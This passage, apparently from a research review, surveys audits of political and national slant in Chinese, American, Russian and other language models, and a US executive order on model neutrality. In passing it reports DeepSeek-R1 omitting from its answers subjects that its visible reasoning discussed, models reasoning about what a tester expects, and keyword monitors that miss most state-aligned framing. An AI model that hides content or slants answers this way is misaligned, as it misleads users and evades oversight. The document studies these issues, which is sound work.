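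The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which is within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. BaiChuan's figure may understate how often it is wrong when it answers, because it refused most questions. If the rate is a share of all responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate.

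Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and newer versions have replaced the other two, GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model that Pan and Xu tested in 2025. The percentages come from the first years of Chinese chatbots and are weak evidence of how often current ones refuse.

### Did the rules cause the gap?

Pan and Xu ran three checks for other explanations, starting with training data. After decades of censorship, Chinese text online contains little about some of these events, so a model trained on it may have learned less about them. If this were the full explanation, Chinese models should do nearly as well as American ones when asked in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

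The second check used the 30 less sensitive questions. If Chinese developers had less computing power or were aiming at a different market, their models should differ from American ones on every subject. But on these questions the gap in refusals shrank considerably and the two groups' answers were of similar length, which counts against both explanations. The check is weaker evidence against gaps in the training data, because censors remove text about sensitive events in particular. Pan and Xu also counted phrases such as "I do not know" as signs of refusal, so some refusals could reflect a real lack of information.

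Finally, Pan and Xu compared release dates. Their version of ChatGLM, released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the three Chinese models released later. American models changed little over the same period. This pattern fits the regulatory explanation, but the comparison relies on a single early Chinese model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

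Together, the checks make regulation a likely cause. Pan and Xu do not claim more than that, because their study is observational and they could not compare the same model with and without the rules.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek's service returns both. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the two to look for subjects that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have censored. For comparison, they added 20 topics with no link to China, such as the US Capitol riot and internet censorship in Iran.

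They scored each response with a simple ratio:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning)

Twelve topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank. In another 72 cases, about 11 per cent, the relevance score was zero, meaning that the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none. This happened more often with specific events than with general issues. Most of these cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or explicit calls for collective action.

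None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero, but this could be due to chance. If the true rate were 11 per cent for every subject, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of finding no zeros among 20. The full distribution of scores is stronger evidence, since the comparison topics scored significantly higher for both events and general issues. A zero does not always mean that R1 changed the subject, because an answer can discuss the same subject in different words.

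Qiu and colleagues then compared R1's answers with answers that another DeepSeek model, V3, wrote from the same reasoning. R1's answers less often included words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government", and more often included words common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, such as "innovation". Qiu and colleagues interpreted this as suppression combined with propaganda. But the words R1 used less often also include "review", "suggestion" and "improve", which suggests that V3 sometimes assessed the reasoning as if it were a draft. This may explain some of the difference.

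The finding about the 72 answers doesn't depend on V3. It shows that R1 could write about these subjects and that something removed them from the answers, but not whether that was R1's own training or a separate filter.

### Where the filtering happens

Some of the filtering in Chinese chat services happens outside the model. An error message that arrives before any reasoning probably comes from a check on the question itself. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found deleted conversations on Ernie Bot and also censorship at the level of the user's account. Their 145-question audit covers only single responses because they sent the questions through a developers' interface rather than the consumer apps, so it may understate the censorship that users in China encounter.

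*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 as hosted by DeepSeek and by Amazon Web Services. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, the answers from DeepSeek's version differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, while the answers from Amazon's version did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, neither version differed significantly from the group. The difference between the two hosts suggests that much of the slant came from DeepSeek's service, although the two may not have been running identical models.

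Yang and colleagues cite *R1dacted*, a 2025 study that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model's own weights. Qiu and colleagues found much less censorship than that study did. They say it used smaller models distilled from R1, which may explain the difference, as well as part of the conflict with the Amazon result.

A newer test supports the same conclusion. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) put sensitive questions to models that European companies offer to their customers. GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, produced propaganda or refusals in 64 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 47 per cent of those in English. The French company Mistral was serving the model, so a filter on Zhipu's servers can't explain these answers. Mendès France is a commentator who campaigns on this subject, and he used his own categories to classify the answers.

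A company that plans to host a Chinese model itself therefore cannot rely on a test of the developer's chatbot.

### What recent models assert

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) tested what 25 models, ten of them Chinese, assert when they do answer. Vals AI's business is evaluating models, so it benefits if buyers believe such differences between models matter.

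Ozerov asked hundreds of open-ended questions in five languages. Each answer received a score between −1 and +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer leans towards China if it does any of three things:

- agrees with official positions and narratives
- describes the Chinese government positively by the standards of a Western liberal democrat
- takes the side of government authority on a question of values

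The definition's viewpoint is at least explicit, but the score combines very different answers. Denying the Tiananmen killings and putting public order before free speech both move a model's score towards +1, although only the first is a factual error.

In the main chart, the six most pro-China models are all Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 comes seventh. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is less pro-China than three American models, so a model's origin does not fully predict its answers. Chinese models sometimes severely criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations, journalists and human rights organisations. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives.

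Most models were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was larger in Chinese models. Some models also gave more pro-China answers when a standing instruction placed them at a company in mainland China rather than one in the United States. Ozerov suspects that models infer from such clues what kind of answer the user expects. If so, no single number can describe a model's slant, and an auditor should report results for the setting in which people will use the model.

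When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results also changed, sometimes substantially, and more models reasoned about what the tester expected. Any audit with fixed options may have the same problem, including the tests of models on V-Dem's questions and on the press freedom index. A home bias measured on a five-point scale may differ in size in ordinary conversation.

Ozerov also ran Chinese models as agents, inside software that lets a model use tools and carry out coding tasks. The models typically refused less, agreed less with official positions and showed less overall lean. The reason is uncertain, but the programming instructions that this software puts around each question might be enough to cause the change. Testing a model as a chatbot could therefore overstate its slant when it works as an agent.

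Slant also appeared in routine tasks that weren't about politics. Some models used official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, as did OpenAI's latest image model. Users may not notice this when they have asked for something else. Several groups have retrained Qwen models to reduce their pro-China lean, with some success, but Ozerov found that the original lean still sometimes appeared.

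### Aleph Alpha's test of balance

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a benchmark on 28 September 2026 with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report on the study, Aleph Alpha sorted answers by whether they gave a balanced explanation, repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position, avoided the question or refused. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers between 17 and 41 per cent of the time. The figure was 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 per cent for Mistral Small.

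Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign models, so it has a commercial interest in finding a large gap. But it publishes its method and examples of the answers, so others can check them.

The bigger difficulty is that a "balanced" answer is not always accurate. Balance is a sensible aim for a question about Taiwan's status, where governments and scholars disagree, but an answer that gave equal weight to a denial that soldiers killed protesters in 1989 would be wrong. The 22-point gap between Claude and Mistral is also nearly as wide as the range among the six Chinese models, so the scores must reflect more than the influence of the Chinese state.

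On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models' answers were mostly balanced. One exception was Qwen 3.6's answer about censorship in the United States, which began with a fair description but ended by defending China's management of the internet.

Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17 per cent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to training data generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, which made up about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in a later stage of Nemotron's training, or fewer than one in 2,000. A small set can matter if it contains most of the examples about Chinese politics, but finding out whether it did would require retraining the model without those examples.

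### The US government's evaluations

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. Readers can't tell from this ratio how common the narratives were, because it would be the same if the rates were 8 per cent and 2 per cent or 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

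In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a relevant question. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528, and 7 per cent in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. CAISI had expanded its questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. It also describes a high score as "highly censored", although agreeing with a talking point is a different fault from withholding information.

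No auditor here has a plainer interest in the results than CAISI. The US government's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the DeepSeek report by saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Politics can also affect when results appear. In August 2026 a former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to findings that auditors with different interests share, such as the stronger slant in Chinese that CAISI, Vals AI and CEIAS all report.

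### From refusing to endorsing

Early audits mostly found refusals, while recent ones mostly find agreement with official positions. Ozerov reports that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse and often endorse those positions. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence, reached a similar view in *Guided Intelligence*. It tested models from ten companies and describes a subtle guiding of opinion on subjects such as religion and culture, well beyond the censorship of familiar topics.

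The best evidence for a change over time comes from Yang and colleagues' comparison of four generations of Qwen, because it used the same questions and scoring throughout. Refusals fell, and state-aligned framing became more common and more overt. The share of answers with this framing that contained outright endorsement rose from 47 to 75 per cent. Typical answers also grew from about 200 to 800 characters, which leaves more room for both facts and framing.

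Comparing refusal rates from different audits is much less reliable. In early 2025, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of Pan and Xu's questions but only 1.9 per cent of Qiu and colleagues' topics, largely because Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as refusals. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions but only 22.5 per cent of the prompts in *Model Audit*, an extension of Waight and colleagues' study of state media. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the same prompts. The *Model Audit* prompts concern leaders of many countries, so they hardly overlap with Aleph Alpha's questions.

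DeepSeek is therefore an exception to the trend, since its latest models still refuse often, while Qwen has largely stopped. The Chinese standard may partly explain the drop in refusals among other models, because it penalises needless refusals and accepts approved answers. Newer models may also be better at producing a fluent answer on any subject. No study has separated these explanations.

Users can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing. Yang and colleagues found that a keyword search caught 73 per cent of refusals but only 4.6 per cent of state-aligned framing. Automated monitoring that searches for apologies would therefore miss nearly all such framing.

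### Differences between Chinese developers

CEIAS tested whether Chinese models bring up their own government when the question is about another country. It asked the same 40 questions about 37 places, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of political opposition, in English and in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far material about China displaced the subject. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

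The table gives the share of answers scoring 2 or 3. The figures leave out questions about Taiwan itself, which CEIAS analysed separately.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, English | Ten most sensitive topics, Mandarin | "What is [country]'s policy regarding Taiwan?", English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 41% | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 8% | 62% | 42% |
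| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | about 14% | about 14% | 86% |

All four companies face the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain these differences. The topic mattered much more than the country, and it made no difference whether the country was friendly to China. Questions about food, geography and history got normal answers, except when they were about Taiwan. Qwen began its answer about Taiwan's national cuisine by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

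These figures are limited because CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used a single judge model. It also used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The scale measures only intrusions about China, so an answer full of errors about Estonia would score 0.

The ranking of developers also changes with the test. Qwen shows little slant in CEIAS's results, but a later Qwen model is second from the pro-China end of Vals AI's chart. GLM-5 seldom gave slanted answers in English when CEIAS asked about other countries, whereas the GLM model that Mendès France tested on Tiananmen, Xinjiang and similar subjects did badly in English. Both the model versions and the questions differ between these tests, and a model may show little slant on Kenya's politics but still follow the official line on China's.

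### Which findings depend on a disputed answer?

Researchers can measure refusal rates without an answer key, so Pan and Xu's main result holds whatever one thinks of China's political system. Their accuracy scores depend mostly on settled questions, as does an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media, and that the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time. Ten claims is a small sample, and the figure can't show much about the effect of a model's origin without a comparison with models from other countries.

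Chinese models also evade some settled questions. In July 2025, contaminated food poisoned hundreds of Chinese children with lead. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about the scandal, responded with assurances that the government puts people's health first and had begun to investigate. Its replies to follow-up questions about who was responsible were equally vague.

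*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help with online influence campaigns. Chinese models often declined, which could mean either that they recognised the harm or that they avoid politics. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers added 50 well-documented claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models, compliance was less than 10 points lower on these claims than on harmless political ones. The two Chinese developers' models declined often enough that the researchers attributed part of their apparent caution to political censorship. However, the list mixes settled questions with disputed ones. One claim, that China's military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, is settled. Another is that Taiwan is "a de facto independent nation", where the facts about who governs Taiwan are clear but the word "nation" is part of the dispute.

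The scores from Vals AI and Aleph Alpha, and probably CAISI's, combine settled questions with ones that experts dispute. They are sound evidence that Chinese models agree with the Chinese government more than most American models do, but they don't show how much of that agreement is error. To show that, the auditors would have to report results on the settled questions separately.

Chinese models may not differ from others on questions of value. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from China, Russia, Europe and the United States for agreement with authoritarian attitudes. The three that agreed most often were Grok 4.1 from the United States, EuroLLM from Europe and GigaChat from Russia, and models from authoritarian countries did not score higher overall. All the prompts were in English, the language in which most Chinese models show the least slant, so a test in Chinese might give different results.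 A model can also defend the Chinese government's record without preferring authoritarian rule in general, so an audit of authoritarian attitudes is not evidence about slant toward the Chinese government, or the reverse.

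## Do models from other countries have national slants of their own?

Most audits of Chinese models ask about subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. These audits can find slant towards Beijing but not towards Washington or Moscow. The American models in Pan and Xu's audit answered nearly every question, so they don't avoid the subjects China censors, but they could still have had a strong slant towards the United States. The researchers found the American models' home bias in press freedom ratings only because they asked about 180 countries.

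### Letting each country's press choose the questions

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, used American and Chinese news coverage of each other's country to choose their questions. They collected 6,382 articles about China from seven American outlets, including CNN and Fox News, and 6,992 articles about the United States from a Chinese search platform that carries Xinhua and other national and regional media. They used software to group the articles by subject, then picked 30 issues from each country's news. The issues from American news included the treatment of Uyghurs and China's role in the fentanyl trade, and those from Chinese news included gun violence and the American plan to annex Greenland.

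The study put each of 60 issues into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. Three framings of each issue and two languages brought the total to 36,000 prompts for each model. A judge model then rated each text from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue. The table shows the results for English prompts. Nearly all the remaining texts were neutral.

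| Model | Origin | US issues, positive | US issues, negative | China issues, positive | China issues, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 22.1% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.3 | United States | 20.9% | 17.8% | 11.9% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 13.7% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen-3 | China | 13.2% | 19.0% | 12.8% | 27.1% |

Each model's net score is its positive share minus its negative share. The American models averaged 13 points higher than the Chinese models on American issues, and the Chinese models averaged 9 points higher on Chinese issues. So each pair was more favorable to its own country than the other pair was, and the gap was no smaller on American issues. All four models are now outdated.

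The American and Chinese columns aren't comparable, so it is safer to compare models writing about the same issues. Every model wrote more negatively about the Chinese issues, but the two lists of 30 issues aren't equally damning. The Chinese list includes cyber-espionage and fentanyl, while the American list includes panda diplomacy and youth exchanges. A positive text also doesn't always favour the country in the heading, since one of the "American" issues is China and Russia's cooperation against the United States.

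Lim and Röttger also compared the effects of model origin and prompt language. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts have the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes differ. Language had the larger effect on average, but origin mattered more on several American topics. For American influence in Latin America, the divergence was 0.096 between American and Chinese models and 0.021 between languages. Origin also had the larger effect for the American response to Houthi attacks in the Red Sea (0.055 versus 0.012) and to pandemics (0.099 versus 0.030). The effect of origin was significantly larger than that of language for six of the 30 American issues and two of the 30 Chinese ones. With 60 tests, about three would look significant by chance, so the borderline cases deserve little weight.

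The two Chinese issues were the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, where the divergence between American and Chinese models reached 0.467 and 0.414, by far the largest effects of origin in the study. The average effect of origin was 0.083 across all 30 Chinese issues, compared with 0.058 for the American issues. Without Uyghurs and Tibet, the Chinese average falls to 0.057. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of questions. In an audit that asked mainly about those two subjects, model origin would appear to matter enormously, and only when the subject is China.

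Like any gap between models, these differences do not show whether the Chinese models are too critical of the US government or the American models are too favorable to it.

### Nine models on 24 issues

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on issues mainly from Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. The study asked each model about each issue in three wordings and took the majority answer. Seven of the models are American, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. The other two are DeepSeek and an early Mistral model from France.

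DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China. Mistral did so on two, Gemini on one, and the rest on none. All nine models, seven of them American, agreed that American foreign policy is imperialist. This is weak evidence against the idea that American models simply defend their own state, because the list contains only one question specifically about the United States.

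Some of the models' preferences have nothing to do with where their developers are based. All nine favoured Greece over Turkey in the dispute over the Aegean islands, and eight favoured India over Pakistan in Kashmir, although none was developed in Greece or India. A preference that nearly every model shares is hard to find by comparing models, just as comparing democracy experts cannot reveal a bias they all have. But the Kashmir result is shaky, because seven of the eight models that favoured India gave the opposite answer to at least one of the three wordings of the question.

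The format may also have encouraged the models to take sides. Many questions asked which country was justified and listed the two names in brackets. The models took a side in almost every case, but a user who asked for an explanation of the Kashmir dispute might get a more balanced answer.

The team is from Qatar University and had Qatari funding, and its list of questions includes one about the blockade that four Arab states imposed on Qatar in 2017. Every model's majority answer was that the blockade was unjustified, and none of the prompting methods reversed it, although Mistral and GPT-4o-mini each gave the opposite answer to at least one wording. The list doesn't simply favor Qatar, since it also includes a question about whether Gulf monarchies treat workers fairly, which every model denied. It reflects debates in Doha, much as an American list reflects debates in Washington.

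### Changing the national labels

Changing the country label on an argument is one way to separate a preference for a country from a preference for its arguments. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tried this with 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, a model read a neutral description and two national viewpoints. It could choose either viewpoint, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading.

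The researchers first presented the viewpoints without labels, then named the country behind each one, and finally swapped the names, so that the American argument was labeled as the Chinese one. The table shows results for events involving the United States and China.

| Model | American view, no labels | Chinese view, no labels | Both incorrect, no labels | Both incorrect, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
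| GPT-4o-mini (United States) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (United States) | 29% | 24% | 5% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 10% | 67% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

Without labels, GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the American view, but Llama, which is also American, had no clear favourite and most often called the two sides equally correct (43 per cent of the time). The clearest preferences were GPT-4o-mini's and a Russian model's, so model origin explains little here. The sample is also small, with only 14 events of this kind, each put to the models three times. A model that picked a side at random for each event would produce a split of 11 to 3 or wider about 6 per cent of the time.

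The preferences may also come from the way the viewpoints are written. Language models drafted some of them, and the researchers revised the drafts. In the example from the Greek Civil War, the American viewpoint names the Truman Doctrine and describes what the United States did. The Soviet viewpoint is vaguer and refers to "a popular movement seeking independence". A model could prefer the American viewpoint because it is more specific.

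Swapping the labels should have settled this, but most of the models began to reject both viewpoints, which was reasonable because the swapped labels were false. For example, a statement praising American aid to the Greek government is plainly not the Soviet position. The test works better with invented conflicts like those in *Poli-Bias*, where changing the names doesn't contradict known history.

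Naming the countries also had mixed effects. GigaChat chose the American view over the Chinese one 71 per cent of the time without labels and 14 per cent with them, when it usually called both equally correct instead. Asking the models to be unbiased changed little. Telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made them choose the Chinese view 93 to 100 per cent of the time, so a company that deploys a model can give it a national slant with one sentence of instructions.

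### Russian models

The evidence on Russian models is mixed. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3 per cent of all responses were refusals, but YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat refused very often in Russian. Both also refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Many of these refusals were canned replies, which suggests that a separate filter produced them.

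This pattern of refusals fits a policy of avoiding domestic politics for a domestic audience, but it doesn't show that the models praise the Russian government when they do answer. The list of Russian-born figures includes both officials and their opponents, and refusing to discuss an official can withhold praise as well as criticism. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which is harder to explain by Russian politics.

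Salnikov and colleagues found no sign of a pro-Moscow slant in GigaChat's judgements of history. In disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union, it chose the American view 64 per cent of the time and the Soviet view 28 per cent. That is 16 events to 7, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the tests in Russian, French and Chinese and reported only marginal differences. One of them works at Sber AI, part of the group that makes GigaChat, and so has an interest in a result that makes the model look independent. The findings also may not apply to views of present-day Russia, since a model could reject Soviet accounts of the Cold War while defending the invasion of Ukraine. Neither study asked the Russian models about that war directly.

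*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how 19 models describe 3,991 prominent people. Each model described a person, then rated in a new conversation how favourable its description was. The researchers grouped the people by 61 political tags, such as support for equality or nationalisation. The three Russian models were relatively favourable to people with tags for traditional morality, nationalisation, and Russia or the Soviet Union. These results are relative to the average of the other groups of models, so they don't show how favourable the Russian models were in absolute terms.

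### European, Gulf and Indian models

Two Gulf models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, stood out most in the same study. The main dimension, which accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation, ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and Jais and Silma were at the conservative end. They were less favourable than other models to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups.

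That is a difference in values, and it may have little to do with the Emirati or Saudi government. Many people in the region hold conservative views without encouragement from the state. An auditor looking for state-aligned slant would have to ask about those governments' own conduct, such as the war in Yemen or the imprisonment of critics. The only estimate of Emirati home bias here, for Falcon in the press freedom study, was close to zero after correction. Both Gulf models in the later comparison are small and old, so the evidence is limited.

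The European evidence is also limited. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was at the progressive end when prompted in French and Spanish, but this is a cultural slant that its developers chose and announced. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) provides the best evidence of a national slant. It compared seven models before and after post-training, and six moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Mistral became pro-French, but only when prompted in French. An audit in English would have missed this shift, and an audit without questions about France might have missed it too.

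There is almost no evidence on Indian models. Neither Noels and colleagues' 14 models nor the 19 in the larger study include an Indian one, and the Kashmir answers show only how foreign models treat India. Testing Indian models on press freedom, Kashmir and elections would be especially useful because the Indian government has publicly disputed democracy ratings.

### What Washington asks of American models

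The American government has also made demands about the political content of models. The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July, sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace.

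The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars them from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a developer can disclose a judgement instead of removing it.

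The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. A developer that wants to keep its federal customers might therefore worry more about answers that sound progressive than about ones that sound nationalist, although the order's principles apply to both.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out such orders, issued the detailed rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from a seller:

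- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies may ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of the seller's own bias tests. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules exempt national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them there. The rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) added them to its mandatory purchasing policy.

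One optional item lets agencies ask whether a seller changed a model to comply with the regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answer could reveal changes made for the Chinese government or the European Union, but not those made for the U.S. government.

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the rules are also weakly enforced. Sellers evaluate themselves, independent tests aren't required, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok adds that agencies kept using Grok after civil society groups, including Hickok's own, complained that it had repeated Holocaust denial talking points. This suggests that officials apply the principles selectively. However, Hickok campaigns for stricter rules and describes procedures, not measured changes in models.

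It is therefore still unclear whether the order has changed any model's answers. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Alali and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025, took the same majority stance on all 24 issues. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the order, probably too soon to reflect it, and none of the questions concerned diversity programmes. A proper test would ask versions from well before and well after the order about the subjects it targets. It would also need foreign models as a control, because newer models differ from older ones for many reasons. It should also include the versions that agencies use, if researchers can get access.

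### Does it matter whether a law requires the slant?

Some people see Chinese slant as fundamentally different because the law compels it. China's rules can require a company to withhold established facts, so a Chinese developer cannot lawfully win domestic customers by offering a franker chatbot. An American developer can refuse federal contracts and still sell to everyone else. American users can also choose between models with different slants. In the 19-model study, Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty.

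The opposing view is that a false impression from a company's habits misleads users as much as one from a censor. Mistral's pro-French shift, for example, has no comparable legal duty behind it. Commercial caution can have similar effects. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused more often than any other Western model that Noels and colleagues tested, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Slant that no law requires can also be harder to anticipate, because no published regulation lists the subjects it affects.

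*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* goes further and argues that neutrality is itself culturally defined. On that view, government rules that demand neutrality are open to political abuse, and it would be better to require openness about design choices and keep many different models available. The American order is a fair example, since it both demands neutrality and names its main opponent. But having many models available helps only users who consult more than one, and it doesn't correct a preference that all the models share.

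The first position is right about causes and remedies. Compulsion helps to explain why the largest gaps between American and Chinese models are on Uyghurs and Tibet, and it means that user complaints are unlikely to change a Chinese model's answers on those subjects. But unforced slant isn't necessarily small. On the other 28 Chinese issues in Lim and Röttger's study, model origin made about as much difference as it did on the American ones. Those figures measure differences in what models write, though, and it would take an experiment on readers to find out whether one kind of slant misleads them more than the other.

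## Does slant follow the developer's country or the language of the question?

The cross-language gap is the difference between one model's answers to the same question asked in two languages. Model origin can't explain such a gap by itself, because the developer is the same both times. Waight and colleagues have done the most thorough work on it, in six linked studies published in Nature in 2026. They argue that governments that control the press also shape the text that models learn from. An American model could then give Beijing's account of China when asked in Chinese, without anyone at the company intending it. They concede that each study has other possible explanations, so their case depends on how well the six fit together.

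### From state-written text to a model's answers

In the first study, the researchers searched CulturaX, the public training collection, for state-written text. They compared its web pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to central government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A page counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of these articles. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off and judged 86 and 95 per cent of them to involve copying.

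Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the average rate of 1.64 per cent, far below the rate for pages about political leaders and institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so the second study tested whether the models had memorized state text. The researchers picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and as many typical of other Chinese web text, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The state phrases were not easier to guess, since their openings had more possible endings in CulturaX. This is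 good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, but not that they changed the models' answers.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, repeats the test on ten newer models and reports higher rates. Changes in method may explain part of the increase. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply is more likely to contain one.

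The third study was the experiment with Llama 2, which the researchers chose because it had been trained on very little Chinese. They further pretrained separate copies on state-scripted news, other news from the state-controlled press, or ordinary Chinese web text. The two sets of news articles matched in topic, year and length. All three kinds of text made the answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the largest effect. The table summarises answers to two of the questions after training on 64,000 extra documents.

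| Extra text | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Ordinary web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its political system is "a hybrid" | Yes, but with many unfair regulations |
| State-scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

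The answers about autocracy follow the expected order, but the answers about elections do not. On elections, ordinary web text produced a more favorable answer than state-controlled news did. That answer was also misleading, because China's other parties operate under the Communist Party's leadership. These answers are only illustrations. The finding comes from comparisons across 144 questions about China, and it held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

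The effect would probably be smaller in a commercial model than in this experiment. The state articles came near the end of Llama's training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The researchers then trained the copies to answer questions using a small set of mostly English examples. When they translated those examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank, so a company's much longer post-training might weaken it further.

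### The same questions in Chinese and English

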